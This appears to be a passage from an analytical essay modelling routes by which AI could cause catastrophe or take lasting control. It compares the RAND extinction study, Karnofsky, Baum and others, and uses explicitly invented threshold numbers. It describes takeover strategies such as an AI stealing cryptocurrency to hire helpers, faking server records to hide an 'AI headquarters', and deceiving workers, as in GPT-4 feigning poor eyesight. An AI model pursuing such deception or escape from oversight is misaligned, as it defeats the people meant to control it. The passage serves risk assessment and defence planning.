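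Other experts are less sure than RAND that humanity would survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* describes a Lancet commission that assessed 17 global threats and found "extinction potential" in only two, nuclear conflict and misuse of AI. The Lancet's accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low. The commission points out that a famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, but this doesn't refute RAND's conclusion, because a famine can reach every region and still leave survivors in each. RAND's conclusion also isn't reassuring about the middle outcome, because a nuclear war that left billions alive could still kill tens of millions.

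The team could not rule out extinction from a pathogen or determine whether it was likely. A pathogen with 99.99% lethality that infected all 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive. A city of ten million would have about a thousand survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

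Reaching communities that had isolated themselves may be a bigger obstacle than lethality, which the team thought could probably come close to 100% in designed pathogens. If a pathogen killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. Claims that a small quantity of something could kill everyone usually leave this out. Broad and Metz write that a gallon of a well-known biological agent could end human life "if suitably distributed", but almost all of the difficulty is in distributing it to eight billion people, some of them hiding.

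The third means was deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls only this one of the three "a true extinction threat", but it also says that AI's role in it is unclear.

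This manufacturing route needs a vast chemical industry but no new science. Hiding that industry would be very hard. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned refrigerant had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret stockpile of 300 million tonnes that leaked 0.1% a year would release 300,000 tonnes annually, more than twenty times as much. Somebody would probably notice the leak if monitoring stations measured that gas.

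Accounts of the RAND report disagree about which scenario it found most feasible. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. That is right about carbon dioxide but overlooks industrial greenhouse gases. The report itself doesn't name a single most feasible scenario. Its firmest finding is that these gases could kill everyone, but it describes a clearer role for AI in designing and spreading pathogens. The pandemic route therefore ranks first for extinction, with low confidence.

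The RAND team also listed four things an AI would need, and thought the attempt would fail without any one of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Apart from the aim, these correspond roughly to hacking, persuasion and self-sufficiency. An AI that tried to cause extinction through a pandemic would therefore need something from all four routes. Its threshold would be at least as high as that of the most demanding part, which is probably self-sufficiency. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to achieve, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with that aim and all three capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

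### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had studied the wrong sequence. People who take power by force show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, but seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

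A commenter objected that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could kill everyone. The Observatory answered that control over a population makes killing it easy, as many genocides have shown. The Observatory is right that this changes the calculation, because RAND's figures about survivors describe an attack on people who are free to hide and fight back. If control makes extinction easy, causing extinction does not require much more capability than gaining lasting control.

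But the Dutch example doesn't show that lasting control takes little capability. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already inside the country, and Allied armies ended the occupation within five years. An AI would need forces of its own or people willing to serve it, and it would have to deal with every country that had not surrendered.

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods. This is fair, because failing to find a plausible method is weak evidence about what a much more intelligent system might find. But nobody can rank a method that hasn't been described, and another commenter reasonably asked the Observatory for a concrete example.

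*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and argues that severity depends partly on whether people can still recover. This helps explain why the rows for extinction and control differ so much. A pandemic leaves ungoverned survivors who can rebuild, so it is a poor way to gain control. Dependence on AI advisers may kill nobody but could leave people unable to manage without them.

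Persuasion ranks first for loss of human control mainly because dependence on AI could begin with systems not much better than today's, whereas an automated army needs a whole industry to support it. The evidence for this ranking is thin. A small group of experts ranked five persuasion scenarios for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) by how much each adds to the risk to human control, and almost every scenario received every rank from at least one participant. Because experts disagree this much about scenarios within one route, comparisons between that route and the other three deserve little confidence.

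Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, would lower persuasion and perhaps the whole row. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as the system trying to persuade them, and it will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive advantage. The assistant could help against outside propagandists, but it would not protect people from its own bad advice. Rapid spread may make lasting control harder, but it also gives dangerous capabilities to more people, which makes the other outcomes more likely.

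Humans may also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI advances. The ranking leaves these scenarios out because, like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, they involve no single attempt to take control.

### How the actor changes the order

| Outcome | Novice with AI help | State or well-funded group with AI help | AI acting for itself |
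|---|---|---|---|
| Damage above $100 billion | Cyberattack | Cyberattack, or a pandemic if the group has an expert laboratory | Cyberattack |
| Tens of millions of deaths | Pandemic, but with very poor odds | Pandemic, unless the state has nuclear weapons | Pandemic with human helpers |
| Extinction | No realistic route | Pandemic, with very poor odds | A combination of routes |
| Lasting control | No realistic route | Automated industry or dependence | Dependence, perhaps followed by automated industry |

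AI helps a novice most with tasks that require little manual skill. A novice can cheaply buy another attempt to break into a computer network, but AI does not supply a trained colleague in the laboratory. The cyber route's lead for economic damage is therefore larger for a novice than for anyone with a laboratory. As AI improves, a novice would probably reach a 50% chance of causing $100 billion in damage through cyberattack before any other route, though this does not mean that a novice has that chance now.

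States have the people and equipment to cross the execution gap on every route, so for them the ranking depends more on spread and persistence. A nuclear-armed state needs no AI to kill tens of millions of people. For another state, a pandemic might require the least capability, but that state would have little reason to start one because it couldn't keep the disease away from its own citizens. Broad and Metz note that deterrence can restrain deliberate threats of this kind. Deterrence lowers the risk but doesn't change the capability threshold. For lasting control, a large state could reasonably prefer automated industry to persuasion, because a lead in weapons doesn't depend on rivals taking its advice.

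An AI acting for itself has most of the capabilities it needs for the cyber route but is far from having those it needs for almost any other. Hacking can also give it computers to run on, which human attackers don't need. For a pandemic, it would have to find people to do the laboratory work or wait for capable robots. It also has a reason to keep its maintainers alive until machines can replace them, so its ranking of the routes may change over time. Manufacturing is of little use to it now but would become very useful once industry could run without people.

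### When combining routes helps

Hacking can raise money for a project, and persuasion can bring in people to carry it out. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI might steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for any work it couldn't do. States already finance weapons in a similar way. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and UN investigators have reported that such thefts help fund the country's weapons programmes.

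Suppose that a plan depends on one physical job, and that the only available volunteers succeed at it 30% of the time. However capable the AI becomes, the plan stays at 30%, so it has no capability threshold. Skilled people would succeed 70% of the time, but the AI must first steal the money to pay them and then persuade them to take part. If it has a chance *q* of succeeding at each of these two steps, the combined plan succeeds with probability

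*P* = *q* × *q* × 0.7

With *q* at 0.9, the chance is 57%. The combined plan reaches 50% when *q* is about 0.85, so it has a threshold, unlike the original plan. Theft and recruitment alone would not have done the physical job.

A weaker AI might succeed at each added step only 60% of the time. The combined plan would then have a 25% chance of success, lower than the 30% with volunteers. In this example, the extra steps make the plan less likely to succeed whenever *q*, the chance of success at each added step, is below about 0.65.

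That assumes the AI gives up if the theft or the recruitment fails. If it could return to the volunteers without anyone noticing, its overall chance with *q* at 0.6 would be 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 44%. How much an extra step hurts the AI's chances therefore depends largely on whether a failure exposes the plan. A failed theft might just leave the AI without the money, whereas a specialist who refuses to help may call the police.

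Routes can also support each other at the later stages. If the response to one attack is only just working, a second attack can make it fail even if neither is overwhelming. For example, if isolation and treatment hold a pathogen's reproduction number at 0.9, new cases per round fall from 1,000 to about 350 after ten more rounds. If cyberattacks on hospitals and laboratories raised the reproduction number to 1.1, new cases per round would instead grow to about 2,600.

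The RAND report similarly says that extinction might not require a pathogen to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons struck the surviving population centres, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A capable attacker might well combine methods, but each needs its own preparation, and the attacks would have to happen close enough together that people couldn't recover in between.

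Combined plans also give defenders more places to intervene. A bank can stop a project by freezing stolen money, and a specialist can stop one by reporting a suspicious offer, even if neither knows what the project is for. These defences work against several routes at once if the plan needs the money or the specialist and cannot easily replace them.

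## Why the total risk depends on the cheapest route

When any one of several routes could cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes possible as soon as the first route does. Making the other routes harder doesn't change when that happens. So two people can agree about robot factories, persuasion and most of what AI will be able to do, yet disagree widely about the total risk because they disagree about one route.

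Call a route open at capability level *c* if its capability threshold is at or below *c*. For one outcome, one actor and one state of the world's defences, let the thresholds of the four routes be *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and *T*₄. The first route opens at the lowest of them:

*T*ₘᵢₙ = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

Nobody knows the thresholds, so an analyst has to give each one a range of possible values. Let *F*ᵢ(*c*) be the probability that the threshold of route *i* is at or below *c*. The route is then still closed with probability 1 − *F*ᵢ(*c*). If the analyst's uncertainty about each route is independent of the others, the chance that all four are closed is the product of the four separate chances. The chance that at least one is open is whatever remains:

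*P*(*c*) = 1 − (1 − *F*₁(*c*)) × (1 − *F*₂(*c*)) × (1 − *F*₃(*c*)) × (1 − *F*₄(*c*))

The chain formula for a single plan multiplies the chances that each step succeeds, because every step has to work. This formula instead multiplies the chances that each route is closed, because safety requires all of them to be closed. Adding a step therefore makes a plan less likely to succeed, while adding a route makes it more likely that at least one plan can succeed.

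### An invented example

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures the general capability of AI, and an analyst describes each threshold with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean is the analyst's best guess. The standard deviation shows how unsure the analyst is, since about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The numbers below are for a single outcome and are made up to show how the formula behaves.

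| Route | Mean threshold | Standard deviation | Chance that the route is open at *c* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| Cyberattack | 65 | 15 | 16% |
| Persuasion | 70 | 15 | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 90 | 15 | 0.4% |

At a capability of 50, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.996, or 62%. A route is open if an attempt on it would succeed at least half the time, so the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone makes an attempt and whether it succeeds.

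| Change | Chance that at least one route is open at *c* = 50 |
|---|---|
| No change | 62% |
| Remove manufacturing | 62% |
| Remove persuasion | 58% |
| Remove cyberattack | 55% |
| Remove all three of these | 50% |
| Raise the mean for the pandemic by 20 | 26% |
| Remove the pandemic | 24% |

Proving that advanced manufacturing could never cause the outcome would be a major scientific result, but here it lowers the total risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing the pandemic route lowers it by 38 points, over three times as much as removing the other three routes together.

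Making the pandemic route much harder is nearly as good as removing it, because once its mean threshold rises by 20 points, most of the remaining chance comes from cyberattack and persuasion. The same limit applies to the level of AI capability at which at least one route is as likely as not to be open. That level starts at about 47. Raising the pandemic route's mean threshold by 20 points moves it to about 57, and raising the threshold by another 20 moves it only to about 59. After that, further work on the pandemic route gains almost nothing unless the thresholds for cyberattack and persuasion also rise.

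### Why the lowest best guess is too high

An analyst might take a best guess for each threshold and treat the lowest guess as the level at which danger begins. This overestimates that level. Suppose there are just two routes, and that each threshold is equally likely to be 40 or 60, independently of the other. Each has a mean of 50. But the lower of the two is 60 only if both are 60, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected minimum is

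0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45

With four such routes, the expected minimum falls to about 41. The minimum can't exceed any single threshold, so its expected value can't exceed the lowest mean. It is below that mean whenever another route might turn out to require less capability. Any route that is easier than expected can lower the minimum, but a route that is harder than expected raises it only if every route requiring less capability is also harder than expected.

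Uncertainty about a route's requirements therefore matters even if the best guess is that they are high. If the standard deviation for manufacturing were 40 instead of 15, the chance that this route is open at 50 would be 16%, and the total would rise from 62% to 68%. Someone who leaves manufacturing out because its mean is 90 must also be fairly sure that the route doesn't open by 50. That confidence is easier to defend for an industry of ordinary robots, whose requirements engineers can list, than for molecular machines that nobody has built. But molecular manufacturing may be impossible at any level of intelligence. An analyst who gives this a 40% chance should cap that route's curve at 60%, and the formula still works.

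### When one advance opens several routes

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably wrong. Developers build general-purpose models, so if AI turns out to be better at long plans than the analyst expected, several thresholds will all be lower than expected. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) allows for a single capability that makes a set of pathways possible. The world's defences aren't independent either, because a government that neglects its hospitals may also neglect its power grid.

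*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) describes independence as the standard assumption in fault tree analysis, an engineering method for tracing how a system can fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current AI risk models make the same assumption, though the facts rarely justify it. They explain that modellers keep assuming independence because the number of correlations to estimate grows quickly as parameters are added. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations, and ten have 45. Four routes have only six, but an analyst who gives each route a separate number for each of the four stages has 16 parameters and 120 correlations, with hardly any data on any of them.

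Suppose the four thresholds are fully dependent, so that they all lie the same number of standard deviations above or below their means. Whenever the cyber route is open at 50, the pandemic route is open too, so the other routes add nothing and the chance that at least one is open is 50%. Removing the pandemic route leaves 16%, the chance for cyberattack alone. Dependence therefore lowers the chance before any route is removed, but it makes the route that requires the least capability matter even more.

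The opposite case, in which no two routes are ever open together at that level, is less natural. The chances would then add up to 75%. This could happen if, say, governments had one budget for all their defences and guarded against some routes by neglecting others. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one route is open at level 50 must lie between 50% and 75%. Some positive dependence seems likely, which would put it between 50% and 62%. In this example, the choice of dependence model matters less than the best guess for the pandemic route.

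### Attack trees

Security engineers have used the same reasoning for decades. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) represented an attacker's goal as the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it as branches. The attacker needs only one branch of an OR node, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. The costs of an AND node's branches add up because the attacker needs all of them. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) states the general rule that a tree's value is the cost of the cheapest set of steps that reaches the goal.

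In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. The owner pays that person more, which raises the cost of a bribe by $60,000, to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person for that amount instead.

His other main example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Schneier pointed out that an attacker would hardly ever try to break the key, because it is much easier to record what the user types or tamper with the program on the user's computer. He compared the longer key to one enormous stake in the ground that the enemy can walk around. Work on preventing the most frightening AI scenario can likewise be wasted if an easier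 route to catastrophe stays open.

Engineers have applied attack trees well beyond email, including to voting schemes, electricity infrastructure and fraud at cash machines, according to *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019). Later versions also allow for uncertain costs. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies the method to known hacking campaigns, gives an example in which exploiting one flaw could cost anywhere from 2 to 10. If another attack were certain to cost 5, the cheapest attack would cost between 2 and 5, and it would make no difference whether the uncertain one cost 6 or 10. Research that narrows the upper end of an uncertain capability threshold can likewise be useless when another route has a lower threshold.

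Capability differs from money in two ways. First, a burglar has to pay the combined price of two steps, but an AI that can do the harder step can often do the easier one too. The capability threshold for both steps is therefore close to that of the harder one, though it may be somewhat higher because both have to succeed in the same attempt. Second, a burglar with $60,000 has to choose one plan, whereas a general-purpose AI can help different people along every open route at the same time. The lowest threshold determines when the danger begins, but once several routes are open, the total risk also depends on how many there are.

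A tree also shows which steps several plans share. Suppose an AI acting for itself has two plans, and both depend on recruiting people, which takes a capability of 45. The rest of the first plan takes 40 and the rest of the second takes 55, so the plans require capabilities of roughly 45 and 55. If defenders block the first plan, the minimum capability required rises to 55. If they instead make recruitment so hard that it takes 70, both plans require 70. The shared step is therefore the better one to defend here, although recruitment on its own harms nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against claiming that blocking one pathway has reduced the overall risk before looking for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

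### How many techniques would have to go

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, posed the problem as a thought experiment. If we could magically rule out certain techniques that an AI might use to take over the world, how many would we have to rule out before the overall risk fell noticeably?

Ngo once treated self-replicating nanotechnology as just one example of a wide class of scenarios. He came to think it was more central, because an AI needs some physical means of acting, and robots in the foreseeable future will be nowhere near able to maintain a civilisation. But he doubted that ruling out nanotechnology would gain much time if an AI could still control people's minds. If that were ruled out too, military, political and economic power would remain as routes. However, he thought nanotechnology good enough to replace all other human technology would be very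 hard to design, so blocking a couple of the easier routes might gain useful time.

Judging by the invented thresholds, the answer seems to depend much more on which techniques are on the list than on how many there are. It also depends on how capable AI has become.

| Routes ruled out | Chance that a route is open at *c* = 50 | Chance that a route is open at *c* = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | Over 99% |
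| Pandemic | 24% | 83% |
| Pandemic and cyberattack | 9% | 55% |
| Pandemic, cyberattack and persuasion | 0.4% | 9% |

Ruling out one well-chosen route cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half at a capability of 50, but at 70 it takes three. Starting with the most demanding routes is much less effective, since ruling out manufacturing, persuasion and cyberattack still leaves a 50% chance at a capability of 50. Ngo's closing thought therefore fits the model better than his starting point. Ruling out nanotechnology first would do little, whereas ruling out one or two easy routes would gain time, though only until AI became capable enough for the next.

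The length of the list also depends on how broadly each item is worded. As one reader told Ngo, the list could have just one item, a ban on doing anything. A ban on nanotechnology may not cover engineered organisms, in which case the AI keeps a route to the same harm that probably requires less capability.

### Taking the exotic abilities away

*Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay by José Luis Ricón on his blog Nintil, works through a version of this exercise. Ricón noticed that many accounts of AI takeover relied on advanced nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly improves itself, or an ability to talk anyone into anything. He found these accounts hard to judge because each ability might have limits that nobody had examined. So in his scenario, nanotechnology can do no more than existing biology, the AI can improve itself only a little, and it manipulates people no better than the most skilled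 human con artist. It also makes no scientific discovery that gives it a radically new weapon.

The AI keeps its speed, its memory and its ability to make plans too complicated for people. Ricón compares it to a company the size of Google whose employees share their thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times as fast as normal. He concludes that this would be enough to pose an existential risk, given time. In one of his sketches, the AI starts a company under a false identity and hires an assistant to represent it in person. The company builds robots, and the AI invents extra colleagues so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done.

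Ricón removed the forms of manufacturing and persuasion that require the most capability but left hacking, biology and ordinary deception. If those remaining routes require less capability, most of the risk would probably remain. Self-improvement makes *c* rise faster but isn't itself a route, so removing it delays when each route opens without changing the capability required.

The exercise shows less than its conclusion may suggest. Ricón assumed that safety research had failed and that the AI had an explicitly harmful goal, so he was asking what such a system could do, not how likely it is to exist. He accepts that the risk is smaller without the three abilities. He also concedes that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he is unsure whether anyone could develop such robots without trial and error. These are large requirements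 for causing extinction or gaining lasting control, and they could raise the capability threshold a lot. He admits in an appendix that the essay never seriously examined nanotechnology. His sketches are a reason to doubt that the case for AI risk depends on exotic technology, but they are much too brief to establish where any threshold lies.

Many replies to AI risk address the most exotic scenario. *Contra EY* argues that an AI without nanomachines would depend on human hands, which is a good reply to Yudkowsky's story. The argument also applies to other laboratory projects by an AI acting alone, but it hardly applies to hacking, and it doesn't apply to a human attacker, who can do the physical work. Someone who finds it convincing should raise their estimate of the capability that manufacturing requires, but should lower their estimate of the total risk only to the extent that the argument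 also raises the thresholds for other routes.

### If an AI needs everything at once

The model fails if the routes are parts of one plan. In the online discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, one participant claims that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant field to conquer the world. The fields discussed include research, engineering and running large organisations. On this view, takeover is an AND node, meaning that it requires all of these abilities, so its threshold is at least as high as that of the most demanding one.

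If we treat the invented thresholds as independent, the chance that at least one of the four routes is open at 50 is 62%, while the chance that all four are open is about 0.003%. If we treat them as fully dependent, the chance that all four are open is 0.4%, the same as for manufacturing alone. So whether an outcome needs one route or all of them can matter more than any of the individual numbers.

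The participant supports the claim by noting how unlikely it is for a human to be close to the best at everything. That is weak evidence about AI, because a person has only one lifetime to practise, whereas a developer can train one model in many fields and run specialised models beside it. The claim still has some force for lasting control, where the AI must overcome every opponent and keep itself running, but almost none for damage above $100 billion. NotPetya's creators caused a tenth of that damage, and they were not the best in the world at anything except perhaps writing destructive software.

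Many outcomes lie between these two extremes. For extinction, each sufficient combination of routes can count as one plan, with a threshold at least as high as that of its hardest part. The model then uses the lowest threshold among the plans. This keeps the model usable, but the plans will share many parts, so their thresholds will be strongly dependent on each other.

### Slower takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far above it. The formula for *P*(*c*) doesn't include the speed of progress. People who expect a slow takeoff often think the risk is lower, but a slower takeoff by itself only delays when AI reaches a threshold. It lowers the chance that AI ever opens a route only if people use the time to raise the lowest thresholds.

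Suppose that AI is at 40 and the cheapest threshold is at 50. If AI gains *g* points a year and defences raise the threshold by *d* points a year, the route opens after

*t* = (50 − 40) / (*g* − *d*) years, as long as *g* is larger than *d*.

If defences don't improve, the route opens after six months when AI gains 20 points a year, and after two years when it gains 5. If defences improve by 4 points a year, the route still opens in under eight months with fast progress, but takes ten years with slow progress. Slower progress and improving defences therefore delay the route far more together than they do separately.

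That result holds for one route. If a second route has a threshold of 65 and nobody improves the defences against it, AI gaining 5 points a year reaches that threshold after five years. The period of safety therefore shrinks from ten years to five, however well the defences against the first route work. Postponing the date further would require improving the defences against both routes.

Takeoff may also begin too late to affect the route that requires the least capability. If human-level AI were at 60 on the earlier scale, there would be a 93% chance that at least one route had opened before takeoff started. Whether AI then took two years or twenty to become superintelligent would affect whether any route opens mostly in the other 7% of cases. The speed of takeoff would matter much more for lasting control if that requires a whole economy of robots.

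Slow progress can even add risk, by giving attackers more time to try. AI may become good enough to help them some time before it is good enough to design a vaccine quickly or repair old industrial software. If these levels are 10 points apart, the dangerous period lasts six months when AI gains 20 points a year and two years when it gains 5. It is unclear whether the extra time for attackers outweighs the extra time for ordinary defences, and the answer may well differ from route to route.

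Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that even smooth AI development can put growing demands on safeguards. They compare the time between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. If important changes arrive every four months and a full response takes six, responses fall behind even though the pace of change is steady. They add that this lag is not necessarily dangerous, since existing restrictions may already cover what the new system can do.

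### A wider gap between thinking and acting

The same test applies to arguments that intelligence alone can't get much done in the world. A wider gap between cognition and action increases the capability required for every route that has to cross it, so the effect on total risk depends on which routes those are.

| What the wider gap raises by 20 points | Chance that at least one route is open at *c* = 50 |
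|---|---|
| Manufacturing only | 62% |
| Pandemic only | 26% |
| Every route except cyberattack | 18% |
| Every route | 4% |

An argument that covered all four routes would be very reassuring, but such an argument is hard to find. Physical experiments are slow, which is a good reason to set the thresholds for pandemics and manufacturing higher but has little bearing on cyberattack. In the example, cyberattack accounts for nearly all of the remaining 18%. Anyone who wants to argue that total risk is low because physical work is slow also needs a separate argument about software, such as that engineers can repair the damage quickly.

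The lowest threshold may also fall as AI capability rises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that design tools, automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis may turn some of biology's physical barriers into informational ones, which AI can help overcome. If AI gains 5 points a year and the threshold falls by 5 points a year, AI would close a 10-point gap in one year, instead of the two it would take if the threshold stayed fixed.

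Changes outside AI are also worth watching because they can make a route to catastrophe easier. A cheap robotic laboratory that didn't vet its customers might lower the barrier to causing a pandemic more in a year than a new generation of language models would.

### Attempts, and routes missing from the list

An open route causes no harm until someone attempts it, so Jackson and colleagues describe AI capability as a source of risk, not a risk in itself. One method they review estimates how often attacks begin, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

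The route that requires the least capability isn't necessarily the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Suppose an attempted pandemic would succeed 60% of the time, but there is only a 2% chance that anyone attempts one in the next decade. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 1.2%. Suppose also that a cyberattack with the same outcome would succeed only 20% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that someone tries one. The chance by that route is 10%. The cyber route is below its threshold but still contributes more than eight times as much risk.

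Schneier dealt with this by matching the attack tree to the attacker. Organised criminals may accept the risk of prison, terrorists may accept death, and bored graduate students will usually avoid anything illegal. The minimum should therefore be taken only over the routes a given attacker would be willing to use. A state that fears infecting its own citizens may rule out a pandemic, so closing that route would do little to stop that state. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible might move to the next route if the first one closed, or give up because no other route suited its aims.

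This also separates two kinds of safety work. Making AI systems safer reduces the attempts they would make on their own, on every route at once, but has less effect on human attackers who have their own models. Better vaccines or better-protected networks raise the capability that both AI systems and human attackers need. Ricón suggested that making society more resilient might be easier than making AI safe. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, compared this to dealing with unsafe self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the roads. His comparison is fair about the expense, since there are far more targets to protect than AI models, but it leaves out the protection that resilience also gives against deliberate human attacks.

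Unlisted routes are a harder problem, because leaving a route out can only make the estimated minimum capability too high. Classical risk assessment works best when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers can't do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments, where new kinds of failure are hard to list.

Suppose the analyst has overlooked a fifth, independent route with a mean threshold of 75 and a standard deviation of 25. The chance that this route is open at a capability of 50 is 16%. Including it raises the total risk from 62% to 68% if all the other routes remain, but from 24% to 36% if defenders have closed the pandemic route. The overlooked route therefore adds twice as much risk once defenders have closed the known route that requires the least capability, so estimates of what a defence has achieved are more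 vulnerable to this mistake than the original estimate of risk.

Schneier had no complete solution to the problem of forgotten attacks. He recommended giving the tree to someone else to add whatever was missing, and repeating this for several months if necessary.

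## What published estimates assume about the cheapest route

If total risk depends mostly on the route that requires the least capability, an author who learns that this route is harder than expected should lower their estimate a lot, while news about other routes should hardly change it. It is difficult to check whether estimates behave this way, because most published ones combine at least three judgements: whether AI reaches some level of capability by a given date, whether anyone (including an AI acting for itself) then attempts a catastrophe, and whether the attempt succeeds. The difficulty of a route mostly affects the third judgement.

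Three invented analysts show why the final number is a poor guide to what people disagree about.

| Analyst | AI is capable enough by 2035 | Someone then makes an attempt | The attempt succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

Suppose three analysts each put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2%, but for different reasons. A thinks every route is hard, B thinks hardly anyone would try, and C thinks powerful AI is a long way off. If a convincing experiment then showed that an attempt would succeed half the time, A's estimate would rise to 20%. B and C would stay at 2% because they had already assumed that success rate.

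### Karnofsky's AI headquarters

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* deals almost entirely with the third judgement. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons to other posts and gives no overall probability. He means defeat literally: AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines a huge population of these systems, each about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer.

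Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on any one weapon. The AI systems could build overwhelming military equipment, infiltrate enough computers to disable everyone else's, develop something like a biological weapon, or combine these. Making one of these much harder would hardly change his conclusion as long as the others remained possible. Proof that molecular manufacturing is impossible would therefore undermine Yudkowsky's scenario but not Karnofsky's.

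However, in all his versions the AI systems first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can safely run computers and factories, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. Human allies might rent the property in their own names. The AI systems might also fake their records so that a company thinks its servers are doing ordinary work, or they might make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters was strong enough, other governments might hesitate to attack it.

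This shared step is the closest thing in his argument to a cheapest route. If companies could reliably tell what their servers were doing, and suppliers checked who was renting large amounts of computing power, all his versions would become harder and his conclusion would be considerably weaker.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AI systems taking the same side. He considers the objection that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, and replies that this doesn't help if they share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but supposing that they meet those conditions is an assumption about alignment. If half of the AI systems helped defend people, a large AI population would give the attackers much less of an advantage. A reader may therefore reject his conclusion because they doubt either that AI systems could secure a headquarters or that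 they would cooperate to get one.

### Baum's seven characteristics

The risk researcher Seth Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, separates ability from goals explicitly. (He is not the Baum who published the letters between Drexler and Smalley.) His outcome is a catastrophe in which one or more AI systems take control of the world, and his actor is a language model or a network of them. He writes the risk as

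*R* = *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ

where *P*ₜ is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and *P*ₖ is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results if it could. *P*ₜ depends on six capabilities adapted from Bostrom's list, without the requirement that each exceed all of civilisation's. *P*ₖ depends on a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals.

Baum compared this list with the models of 2023 and early 2024 and judged *P*ₜ to be low, perhaps very low. The models' clearest weakness was strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important capability. He cites a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed. Its output was "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

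He doesn't rank routes, but he finds it hard to imagine any takeover without significant strategizing, so his estimate depends on a capability that all the routes require. Making one route easier or harder changes his estimate little while models lack that capability, but once they have it, he loses his main reason for thinking *P*ₜ is low.

Models have since improved in at least four of his six areas:

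- Strategizing: Claude Mythos Preview has carried out AISI's simulated network attack from start to finish.
- Hacking: Baum saw language models mainly as tools for human hackers. AI agents have since breached real organisations during tests.
- Social manipulation: his best-known example was GPT-4 pretending to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In 2026 AI out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversations.
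- Technology research: he thought the most capable research models were specialised ones. GPT-5, a general model, has since planned laboratory experiments.

So Baum's comparison is out of date, and *P*ₜ should now be higher than he judged it in 2024. It is hard to say how much higher, because most of these results come from controlled tests. He recommended watching for this kind of progress and suggested it could justify stronger measures, such as halting development until developers had dealt with the danger.

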